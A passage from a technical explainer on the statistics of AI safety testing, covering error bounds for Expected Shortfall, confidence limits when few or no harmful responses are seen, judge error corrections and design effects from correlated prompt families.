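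With 10,000 responses and α = 1%, this bound reaches 5% only at t = 1.22, which is more than the length of the whole scale. The factor α² is responsible. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the possibility that every term swings across its full range, but at most a share α of responses makes the term differ from q at all. The variance of a term is therefore at most 1/α. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, gives

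P(estimate ≥ ES + t) ≤ exp(−αNt² / (2 + 2t/3))

The 5% margin is now 0.25 instead of 1.22. A tester who halves the tail fraction α needs twice as many responses for the same margin if the exponent contains α, and four times as many if it contains α². *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) compares the published bounds and reports that Brown obtained the better dependence on α in only one direction. Wang and Gao (2010) refined his analysis to remove this weakness, but their bound still requires scores with both a minimum and a maximum.

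Underestimates are more dangerous in a safety test and harder to bound, because the plug-in estimator chooses its threshold to make the result as small as possible. Mhammedi and colleagues reduce the problem to an ordinary average. They give each score above the true quantile the weight 1/α and each score below it the weight 0, so that the weighted scores have the true ES as their mean. The average of these weighted scores differs from the plug-in ES mainly because the number of scores above q is not exactly Nα, and they bound that discrepancy separately. For scores between 0 and 1, with ℓ = ln(1/δ), they obtain with probability at least 1 − 2δ

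ES − estimate ≤ max{ √(12·ES·ℓ / (5αN)), 3ℓ/(αN) } + ES · ( √(ℓ/(2αN)) + ℓ/(3αN) )

The margin shrinks with the true ES, so it is smaller for a model with a mild tail. Suppose harm scores are 0 or 1, the harm rate is 0.5% and α = 1%, so the true ES is 0.5. With 10,000 responses and 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 0.28 too low. The central limit theorem would give a margin of 0.12. If the harm rate is instead 0.1%, the true ES is 0.1 and the margin from the bound is 0.13. Since the true ES is unknown in practice, Mhammedi and colleagues also show how to rearrange the inequality so that only the estimate appears on the right.

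Another approach uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to find the worst distribution compatible with the sample, as Chen and colleagues do in one version of their conformal method. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) derived a bound this way that requires a maximum score, but not a minimum score or a continuous distribution. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) derives an equivalent bound as a special case of a more general comparison between two distributions. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is very sharp in practice, although its dependence on α is not optimal. At α = 1% and 95% confidence, the bound equals the maximum score until N exceeds about 15,000.

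### Unbounded scores with light tails

Many scores have no natural maximum. Exponential bounds are still possible if the tail falls quickly enough. A score X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E[e^(θ(X − μ))] ≤ e^(θ²σ²/2) for every θ

This holds for normal scores and all bounded ones. A sub-exponential score has to satisfy the inequality only for θ close to 0, so exponentially distributed scores are included.

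Kolla and colleagues presented the first ES bounds for these two classes, but the bounds cover only overestimates. In their 2018 version, the sub-Gaussian theorem also assumes that σ is smaller than (q − μ)/√(2 ln(1/α)), which is impossible for a sub-Gaussian score. Such a score exceeds q with probability α, which can be at most exp(−(q − μ)²/(2σ²)), so σ must be at least (q − μ)/√(2 ln(1/α)).

Mhammedi and colleagues give bounds on underestimation with explicit constants for both classes. In the sub-Gaussian case, the bound on the probability of a large error includes the term 2·exp(−α²Nt²/(2σ²)), plus an allowance for the uncertain number of tail observations. The α² makes the bound very loose when α is small. For standard normal scores, 10,000 responses and α = 1%, it guarantees only that the estimate is at most about 3.3 too low at 95% confidence, although the true ES is 2.67 and the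 standard error is 0.046. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that α can replace α² here, as it does for bounded scores.

For sub-exponential scores, the exponent in their bound grows like t² for moderate errors but only like t for large ones. *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures* (Pandey, Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) compares other results, including an earlier two-sided bound for sub-Gaussian scores that decays like exp(−c√N·min(t, t²)) and its counterpart for sub-exponential scores, which has N^(1/3) in place of √N. Increasing N a hundredfold multiplies the exponent by only 10 in the first of these bounds and about 5 in the second. For normal scores, Pandey and colleagues prove the full rate exp(−cNt²) once N is large enough, but for a modified estimator that sets every score above σ√(2 ln N) to 0, so a tester has to know σ to use it.

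### Why one extreme score is enough

Heavy tails make an exponential bound on overestimates impossible. The plug-in ES averages the Nα largest scores, so if no score is negative, it is at least the largest score divided by Nα. A single score of Nαt therefore makes the estimate at least t, whatever the other scores are. When such a score is rare, the probability that N responses contain one is about N·P(X > Nαt).

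For exponential scores with mean 1, this is N·e^(−Nαt), which still falls exponentially. For Pareto scores, where P(X > s) = s^(−a), it is

N · (Nαt)^(−a) = (αt)^(−a) · N^(−(a − 1))

Bartl and Eckstein use this to show that if a > 2, so that the variance is finite and the central limit theorem applies, the probability of overestimating ES by a fixed amount is at least half the expression above, with t equal to the true ES plus that amount. At a = 2.2, collecting ten times as many responses reduces this lower bound by a factor of only 16.

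For a test with 3,250 such scores and α = 10%, the true ES is 5.22 and the standard error is 0.45. If a sample's estimate is exactly right, replacing one score at the edge of the tail with a score of about 1,630 raises the estimate by 5. About 0.03% of tests contain a score that large. An error of 5 is about eleven standard errors, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁷ under the normal approximation.

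Large errors can be even more likely under other distributions than under the Pareto. For any given N and ε within certain limits, Bartl and Eckstein construct a distribution with finite variance for which the error exceeds εσ with probability at least 1/(16Nε²), where σ is the standard deviation in the central limit theorem for ES. Their example is a score that is almost always 0 and very rarely enormous. Nearly every test contains no enormous score and slightly underestimates ES, while the rare test that contains one overestimates ES by a wide margin.

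If an estimate is normally distributed, a margin of about √(2 ln(2/δ)) standard errors keeps the probability of a larger error to at most δ. In the worst case, the required margin grows like 1/√δ. The two expressions are 2.7 and 4.5 for δ = 5%, but 5.4 and 1,000 for δ = one in a million.

Only overestimates are affected in this way. The probability of underestimating ES by a fixed amount falls exponentially as the sample grows, which can be shown by capping every score at some high value B. Capping never raises the plug-in ES, and if B is high enough, it lowers the true ES by less than half the error. So if the uncapped estimate is too low by the full error, the capped estimate is too low by more than half of it. The probability of that falls exponentially because the capped scores are bounded above. For a fixed error in a heavy-tailed safety test, the polynomial risk is therefore the risk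 of overestimating the harm. The exponential rate for underestimates can still be very small if much of the harm comes from extremely rare scores, because B then has to be very large.

A false alarm can matter when a tester uses ES to choose between models. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that under heavy tails a single observation can reverse the choice, even if one option is clearly better. The probability of a reversal falls only as a power of N. When tails are heavy and the quantile is high, its error is typically much smaller than that of ES, according to *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010).

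### Errors of intermediate size

Moderate deviations are errors of z standard errors, where z grows with N but more slowly than √N. They lie between the ordinary errors described by the central limit theorem and errors of fixed size. *Moderate Deviations for Importance Sampling Estimators of Risk Measures* (Nyquist, 2013) derives their probabilities for the quantile and ES, with ordinary sampling as a special case. Under suitable conditions, the logarithm of the probability is approximately −z²/2 for large N, so the normal formula remains a usable guide well beyond two or three standard errors.

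Heavy tails limit the range of errors over which the normal formula works for ES. For Pareto scores with tail index a and N responses, an error larger than roughly √((a − 2) ln N) standard errors, ignoring constants, is more likely to come from a single extreme observation than from many small deviations adding up. This threshold is about 4.3 standard errors with a = 4 and 10,000 responses. With a = 2.2 and 3,250 responses, it is only 1.3, so the normal formula is of little use for judging large errors.

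### An estimator built from blocks

A different estimator can restore exponential decay without light tails. Bartl and Eckstein limit the influence of extreme scores by checking the plug-in ES of the full sample against estimates from smaller parts of it:

1. Compute the plug-in ES from all N scores.
2. Split the sample into n blocks of m scores each and compute the plug-in ES of every block.
3. Sort the block estimates and take two quantiles near their middle, at levels β₁ and β₂ between 0.35 and 0.65.
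4. Return the full-sample estimate if it lies between these two values. Otherwise return whichever of the two is closer.

If β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5, the result is the median of the block estimates. This resembles the median-of-means method for estimating ordinary averages. Mulumudi and colleagues also adapt that method to ES, combining it with a cap on large values.

One extreme score can ruin the estimate from its own block but doesn't affect the others. Bartl and Eckstein use blocks of about 11/ε² scores to obtain an error of εσ. Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only a finite variance, then shows that each block estimate is accurate enough with probability at least 90%. The final result can be wrong only if at least 30% of the blocks are wrong. The blocks are independent, so the probability of this is at most e^(−n/50).

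Their theorem assumes that the variance σ² is finite and that the quantile function rises with a slope of at most L between the levels 1 − 2α and 1 − α/2. With the constants from their proof, it states that for every ε below √α/6 and every N of at least 140/ε²,

P(|estimate − ES| ≥ εσ + 10Lε²) ≤ exp(−Nε²/700)

The term with L corresponds to the second-order error of the plug-in estimator. No estimator can do better, except in the constants. Bartl and Eckstein prove this by constructing two distributions with clearly different ES values whose samples are identical with probability at least e^(−Nε²). Any estimator then returns the same number for both distributions, so it must be wrong about at least one.

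They tested the method on the Pareto example above, with a = 2.2, α = 10% and N = 3,250. They split the scores into 13 blocks of 250 and set β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.6. Many block estimates are slightly low and a few are very high, so their median tends to be too low. Setting β₂ above 0.5 partly corrects for this. A million simulated tests gave the following results.

| | Plug-in ES | Block estimator |
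|---|---|---|
| Tests with an error above 1 | 13,637 | 1,568 |
| Largest estimate (true ES 5.22) | 98.98 | 7.83 |

The plug-in estimator also makes fewer large errors than expected under the normal approximation. An error of 1 is 2.2 standard errors, which would imply about 28,000 large errors. A few enormous overestimates account for much of the variance, so moderate errors are rarer than the standard error implies and extreme ones are far more common.

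In further simulations, the block estimator was almost as accurate as the plug-in ES for normal and lognormal scores. When Bartl and Eckstein raised three of the 3,250 scores to random values, typically in the hundreds, the block estimator remained stable while the plug-in ES was badly distorted. This stability would help a tester whose judge occasionally returns an extremely high score by mistake. When a = 1.5, the variance is infinite and the theorem does not apply, but the block estimator still clearly outperformed the plug-in ES.

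### What the proven constants require

The simulations support the method at realistic sample sizes much better than the theorem does. At α = 1%, ε has to be below √0.01/6 = 1/60. For the failure probability to be at most 5%, Nε²/700 must be at least ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The theorem therefore requires

N ≥ 700 × 3.0 × 3,600 ≈ 7.5 million

Even then the guaranteed margin is wide. For exponential scores, σ is 14.1 and L is 200 over the required range, so the margin is 14.1/60 + 10 × 200/3,600 ≈ 0.79. The central limit theorem gives the plug-in ES a margin of about 0.01 at the same sample size. Bartl and Eckstein did not try to find the best constants and believe much better ones are possible. At α = 1%, they expect results similar to those in their simulations with ten times as much data, or about 32,500 scores in blocks of 2,500.

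Safety testers have another reason for caution, because the block estimator does not distinguish faulty scores from real catastrophes. Suppose one response in 10,000 scores 1,000 and all others score 0. At α = 1%, the true ES is 10. A test of 32,500 responses contains about three catastrophic ones on average, usually in two or three of the 13 blocks. With β₂ = 0.6, the upper limit stays at 0 unless at least five blocks contain one, so the block estimator returns 0 in about 86% of tests. The plug-in ES is 0 only when the test contains no catastrophic response, which happens in 4% of tests.

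## What does a test with no harmful response, or only a few, establish?

When a test scores each response as harmful or harmless and finds no harmful ones, the plug-in estimate of the harm rate p and its estimated standard error are both 0, although the true rate may well be higher. The number of harmful responses in n independent trials follows the binomial distribution, so a tester can still calculate which harm rates are compatible with the result.

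### No harmful responses

If each of n independent responses is harmful with probability p, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small clinical trials. Because ln 0.05 is almost −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At n = 30, the approximation gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, and the gap narrows as n grows.

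If none of 10,000 responses is harmful, the bound on the harm rate is 3 in 10,000. A model with that harm rate would produce about 300,000 harmful responses in a billion. The ES of a 0-or-1 score is p/α for small p, so the bound on the ES at α = 1% is 0.03.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate is above 3 in 10,000, fewer than one test in 20 would produce no harmful response. The 95% is not the probability that the rate lies below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

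Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan sample sizes. In their example, a cancer drug causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an added therapy and none loses hearing, that is enough to conclude with 90% confidence that the therapy brings the rate below 31%. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 responses, none of them harmful.

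A test of exactly 2,995 responses will often fail a model that meets the target. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, all 2,995 responses will be harmless only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of no harmful responses, the true rate has to be about 1/28 of the limit.

### One to five harmful responses

If the test finds k harmful responses, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives both an upper and a lower limit on the rate of harm. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer harms would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. For 10,000 responses, the limits are as follows, in harms per 10,000.

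| Harms observed | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 10.5 |

One harmful response raises the one-sided bound only from 3.0 to 4.7. A tester who wants to rule out a rate of 0.1% can therefore allow for one harmful response by collecting about 4,740 responses instead of 2,995, provided they fix the test size in advance.

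The limits are nearly the same for any large n when expressed as harms per n responses. Public health offices use this property for rare events such as deaths. The *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* prints the limits as multiples of the observed count, 0.025 and 5.57 for a single event. In small samples, these multiples make the interval slightly too wide. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, reports 3 safety failures in 90 cases for Claude, with an exact interval of 0.69% to 9.43%. The multiples for three events would give an upper limit of 9.74%.

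Comparing two small counts gives even weaker evidence. In the same benchmark, models that followed a policy for adapting to the user failed 6 of 72 cases, while unmodified models failed 1 of 72. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the policy might have made the models much less safe or had no effect.

The lower limit matters to anyone who wants to prove that a model causes harm at some minimum rate. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the limit stays at zero until the first harmful response appears, which can take a very large sample when p is small.

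### Why the normal approximation fails

The usual interval for a proportion comes from the central limit theorem:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of harmful responses. With no harms, the interval shrinks to the single point 0. With one harm in 10,000 responses, it runs from −0.96 to 2.96 per 10,000, so it includes impossible negative rates and stops at about half the exact upper limit. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) adds that clinical studies without adverse events often reported no interval at all, because the usual approximations do not work at zero.

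In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each, and repeated the experiment five times. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time.

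The problem is far worse for rare harms than these averages suggest, because few of the simulated rates were close to 0. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, about 90% of tests with 100 prompts produce no harmful responses and therefore an interval of zero width at 0. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true rate less than 10% of the time. Larger samples help only if they contain enough harmful responses. With 10,000 responses and a true rate of 0.01%, coverage is still only 63%.

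Coverage can even fall as the sample size increases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculate that for a true rate of 0.5% it rises to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The extra observation moves the upper end of the interval for one observed harm from just above 0.5% to just below it, so the interval misses the true rate in the approximately 15% of samples with exactly one harm.

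Both papers recommend the Wilson interval as one replacement. For each possible true rate p, it uses the standard error that p implies instead of the one estimated from the observed rate p̂, so its width does not shrink to zero when no harmful responses are observed. After 10,000 responses with none harmful, its upper end is 3.84 per 10,000. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to the exact interval, which they consider too wide.

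For very rare harms, the exact interval has an advantage that their simulations do not show. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, while the Wilson interval's coverage can drop to 84% when the true rate is just below 0.18/n. In that range, a single harmful response puts the whole Wilson interval above the true rate, which is at least an error on the cautious side.

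Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the test result with a prior, a distribution of beliefs about p before the test. They use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, to keep subjective beliefs out of the result. After a clean test, the uniform prior gives almost the same one-sided 95% bound as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and gives a bound of about 1.9/n.

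Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, see such conflicts as a reason to use a prior that reflects real knowledge. In a safety test, however, the choice of prior can matter more than the data, because 10,000 responses with no harmful one are nearly as likely when the true rate of harmful responses is one in 100,000 as when it is one in a million.

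### How far a clean test moves the odds

An upper bound does not tell us how much a test should change anyone's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches this by comparing two possible harm rates, an elevated rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀. A tester starts with some odds between them and multiplies these by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test result under p₁ divided by its probability under p₀. For n independent responses, the two ratios are

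no harm: Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n ≈ e^(−n(p₁ − p₀))

one harm: Λ₁ = (p₁/p₀) · [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − 1)

Kaur's main example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, with p₀ set to half of p₁. Converted from bits to multiples of the odds, the results are:

| Elevated rate p₁ | Acceptable rate p₀ | Odds after no harm | Odds after one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
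| 0.5% | 0.25% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

At 1%, a test with no harmful response is strong evidence for the lower rate. At 0.1%, it is very weak evidence, since a tester who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. One harmful response would instead raise it from 50% to 61%.

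A test with no harmful responses needs about ln F/(p₁ − p₀) responses to divide the odds of p₁ against p₀ by a factor F. If p₀ is again half of p₁, dividing the odds by 10 takes 458 responses at p₁ = 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. A test of 10,000 responses, none of them harmful, would divide the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by about 150, but the odds of 0.01% against 0.005% by only 1.6.

Kaur derives the required factor from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, a clean test has to divide those odds by 100. This takes twice as many samples as dividing them by 10.

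Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that any one result can move the odds within a given budget. With 100,000 independent prompts and p₀ at half of p₁, even a test with no harmful response cannot halve the odds if p₁ is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that evidence of safety against rarer harms must come from something other than a larger benchmark of this kind.

A clean test and a single harm carry equally strong evidence at what Kaur calls the crossing rate. Let r = p₀/p₁. On a logarithmic scale, a clean test moves the odds down by about n·p₁(1 − r), and one harm moves them up by ln(1/r) minus the same amount. The two are equally large when

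p₁ = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For 520 prompts and r = 1/2, one harmful response and a clean test are equally strong evidence when p₁ is 0.13%. One harmful response is the stronger evidence when p₁ is lower than that, and the weaker when it is slightly higher. At 0.27%, twice that rate, one harmful response is not evidence either way, and when p₁ is higher than 0.27%, it supports the acceptable rate. With p₁ = 1%, for instance, we would expect 5.2 harmful responses in 520 under the elevated rate and 2.6 under the acceptable one, so finding just one supports the acceptable rate. Kaur's statement that a clean test outweighs a single failure at this rate therefore compares two results that both support the acceptable rate.

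All these figures depend on the two rates compared. If the acceptable rate is a tenth of p₁ instead of half, the crossing rate for 520 prompts rises to 0.25%. At p₁ = 0.1%, one harm then multiplies the odds by 6.3 instead of 1.54, and a clean test multiplies them by 0.63 instead of 0.77. If the alternative is that the model can never produce the harm, a single genuine case rules that alternative out, while a clean test barely changes the odds when the harm is rare.

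The figures also assume independent trials. Similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, so a test is more likely to find no harmful response at any given harm rate, and finding none is weaker evidence that the rate is low. In Kaur's framework, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial.

Such a trial can still be strong evidence. If an attack campaign would succeed with probability 90% against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. About 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would have the same effect if the unsafe model responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and the safe one to 0.05%. If the campaign would instead succeed against the safe model with probability 85%, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. These probabilities are illustrative, and measuring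 the first one, 90% here, requires a model known to be unsafe.

### When the judge's errors outnumber the harms

So far, we have assumed that the judge classifies every response correctly. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses it flags. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who measure harmful content on Pinterest, use the relation

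flagged share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

When harm is rare, almost all responses are harmless, so the second term stays close to f however small p is. Missed harms can lower the result by at most a factor of s, but false positives can raise it to any multiple of p. Even if f is only as large as p, false positives make up about half of the responses the judge flags.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It flags 9 of the harmful responses and about 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The reported harm rate is 0.59%, almost six times the true rate of 0.1%.

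Solving the relation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.005895 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005) = 0.001, which is the true rate. But the flagged share varies by chance, and about one such test in ten would produce a negative estimate. The tester also has to estimate s and f from responses that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an interval that includes this uncertainty. If people label 2,000 harmless responses to estimate f, the paper's variance formula gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, twice the true harm rate.

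If people instead labelled 2,000 randomly drawn responses and ignored the judge, the standard error would be 0.07 points. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. At low harm rates, false positives must be rarer than the harm. Their interval performed well in simulations and on human preference data, but almost all of these tests used rates far above those of rare harms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, meaning the judge barely distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones.

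Having people check everything the judge flags often takes less work. In the example, they would read 59 responses and find the 9 that are truly harmful, so the estimate would need correcting only for harmful responses the judge missed. Similarly, when their measured rate suddenly rises, Dobi and colleagues send the most influential flagged items to experts.

The rule of three also limits how precisely a very low false-positive rate can be measured. A judge that flags none of 2,000 harmless responses could still have a false-positive rate of 0.15%. *The First Positive* describes the same problem in medicine. For a condition that affects one person in 250,000, a perfectly sensitive test with one false positive per 13,000 healthy people is correct for only 4.9% of those who test positive.

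Missed harms matter most when the judge flags nothing. The upper bound on the true rate is then 3/(s·n), where s is the judge's sensitivity and n is the number of responses. If the judge has a sensitivity of 20% and flags none of 10,000 responses, the bound is 15 harms per 10,000, instead of 3 for a judge that misses nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for AI agents that handle transactions recognized only about a fifth of known defect patterns, and on one dataset it flagged nothing. When the sensitivity is unknown, as it often is, a test with no flags puts almost no limit on the true rate.

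### Bounding a rate costs less than estimating it

Estimating a harm rate takes many more responses than showing that it lies below some limit. For a rare harm with rate p, the 95% margin of error from n responses is about 1.96 · √(p/n). For the margin to be 10% of p, n has to be about 384/p, which means expecting about 384 harmful responses. Ruling out the same rate takes only about 3/p responses if none of them are harmful.

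| Harm rate | Clean responses needed to rule it out | Responses needed to estimate it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 384,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.8 million |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 38 million |

The estimate requires about 128 times as many responses as the bound at every harm rate, unless the tester uses a sampling method that makes harmful responses more common. With 10,000 ordinary responses, a tester can reach 10% precision only if the harm rate is at least about 3.7%.

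## What happens when prompts resemble one another, or one prompt is sampled many times?

The binomial calculations above assume that responses are independent. Many test sets violate this assumption because they contain many variants of each of a few hundred templates or topics, and a model that fails on one variant is more likely to fail on the others. Sampling the same prompt many times has a similar effect. In both cases, the test provides less information about the tail than the same number of responses to unrelated prompts would.

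### The design effect

A prompt family is a group of prompts made from one template, topic or original prompt. Suppose a test has N responses, one per prompt, and the prompts come in families of m. As with independent samples, the error of the sample quantile depends on how much the number of scores above the true quantile q varies from test to test.

Give each response a 1 if its score exceeds q and a 0 if it does not. Each of these indicators has variance α(1 − α). Let ρ be the correlation between two indicators from the same family. The family's count is the sum of m indicators, so its variance consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

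variance of a family's count = mα(1 − α) + m(m − 1)ρα(1 − α) = mα(1 − α) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the families are independent of one another, their variances add up. The variance of the total count is therefore Nα(1 − α), as for independent responses, multiplied by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The rest of the earlier derivation stays the same, so with many families

variance of the quantile estimate ≈ α(1 − α) / (N f(q)²) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

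Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would produce the same variance. Suppose the 10,000 responses in the running example come from 400 families of 25, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 2,940. For exponential scores and α = 1%, the standard error of the quantile rises from 0.0995 to 0.18. Kaur uses the same values of m and ρ to illustrate the correction for harm rates in safety benchmarks.

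Even a correlation of 0.1 means that once one response exceeds q, each of the others in its family exceeds q with a probability of 10.9% instead of 1%. Adding variants to existing families helps little. Doubling every family to 50 prompts raises the effective sample size only from 2,940 to 3,390, and no number of variants can raise it above 400/0.1 = 4,000. Doubling the number of families to 800 instead raises it to 5,880 with the same number of responses.

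### The correlation of scores can mislead

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the event that one score exceeds q and the event that another does. It can be much lower or much higher than the correlation between the scores themselves.

Take scores that are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two from the same family. At α = 1%, the probability that both exceed the quantile is about 0.13%, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. The exceedance correlation is therefore (0.0013 − 0.0001)/0.0099, or about 0.12. It falls further as the tail fraction shrinks:

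| α | Exceedance correlation | Design effect for families of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 2.3 |

Using the score correlation of 0.5 would give a design effect of 13 in every row and greatly overstate the error. In a normal distribution, an extreme score usually requires an extreme contribution from both the individual prompt and its family, so other prompts in the family are rarely as extreme.

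The opposite happens when a whole family fails together, for instance because its template contains a jailbreak, a trick that gets around the model's safeguards. Suppose 0.9% of families fail this way and all their responses score between 4 and 5, while all other scores are independent and standard normal. The correlation between scores in the same family is only 0.15, but at α = 1%, nine tenths of the exceedances come from failing families, and the exceedance correlation is 0.90. The design effect for families of 25 is then almost 23, so 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 440 independent ones.

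Even the corrected standard error is unreliable in this case. A test of 400 families contains 3.6 failing families on average. In about 29% of tests it contains five or more, and then over 100 responses score above 4, so the estimated 1% quantile is also above 4, while the true quantile is 3.09. A design effect describes only the variance, and the normal approximation also requires enough families in the tail.

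### Expected Shortfall

The error of the ES estimate comes from the average of the excesses (X − q)⁺, so its design effect uses the correlation between two excesses in the same family. That correlation depends on how often family members exceed q together and on whether their scores are similarly high when they do.

For exponential scores with an exceedance correlation of 0.1, the correlation of the excesses is 0.05 if the sizes of the excesses are independent when two members of a family both exceed q. If the two excesses are always equal in that case, the correlation is slightly above 0.10. With 400 families of 25, the standard error of ES is 0.21 with independent sizes and 0.26 with equal sizes, compared with 0.141 for independent responses.

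### Standard errors from the data

The tester does not know ρ, and families often differ in size. Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, avoid both problems by using the observed products of deviations within each family. Evan Miller recommended them for language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For n scores sᵢ with average s̄,

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

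where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses from the same family. If scores in a family tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. This corresponds to a design effect of 9.3, so the benchmark's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. These figures are for average scores on tests of ability, and the design effect in the tail of a harm score could be larger or smaller.

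To apply the method to the quantile, the tester can score each response 1 if it lies above the sample quantile and 0 otherwise, then calculate the clustered standard error of the share of 1s. In the example with ρ = 0.1, that standard error is about 0.18 percentage points, or 18 responses out of 10,000. An approximate 95% interval for q then runs from the 136th to the 64th largest score. For exponential scores, this is typically from 4.30 to 5.05, compared with 4.43 to 4.82 for independent responses. For ES, the tester again raises every score below the sample quantile to the quantile, then calculates the clustered standard error of the average and divides it by α.

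Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few families. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests in which questions came in groups of varying difficulty. Both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true success rate too rarely. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at all sample sizes. In this model, each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, so the number of successes per group is beta-binomial. The comparison favours the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from its own model and priors. In further simulations with different true success rates, its coverage got worse but generally did not fall below that of the methods based on the central limit theorem.

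For rare harms, the number of families containing a harmful response matters more than the total number of families. If no response is harmful, the clustered and ordinary standard errors are both 0. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula and recommends the beta-binomial model here too. For 400 families of 25 responses, none of them harmful, and ρ = 0.1, that model gives an upper bound of 6.1 harms per 10,000 responses. The binomial formula gives 3.0 if the families are ignored and 10.2 if it uses the effective sample size of 2,940.

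### Several responses to one prompt

Responses to the same prompt also form a family. For a 0-or-1 harm score, ρ is the variance of the elicitation probability between prompts, divided by the total variance p(1 − p). The earlier model in which every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.1% has a ρ of 0, so 25 responses to each of 400 prompts are as informative about the harm rate as 10,000 different prompts. The model that always fails on one prompt in a thousand has a ρ of 1, so the 24 extra responses per prompt add no information, and 67% of tests contain no harmful response.

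More generally, let B and W be the between-prompt and within-prompt parts of a score's variance. With n prompts and k responses to each,

variance of the average score = (B + W/k) / n

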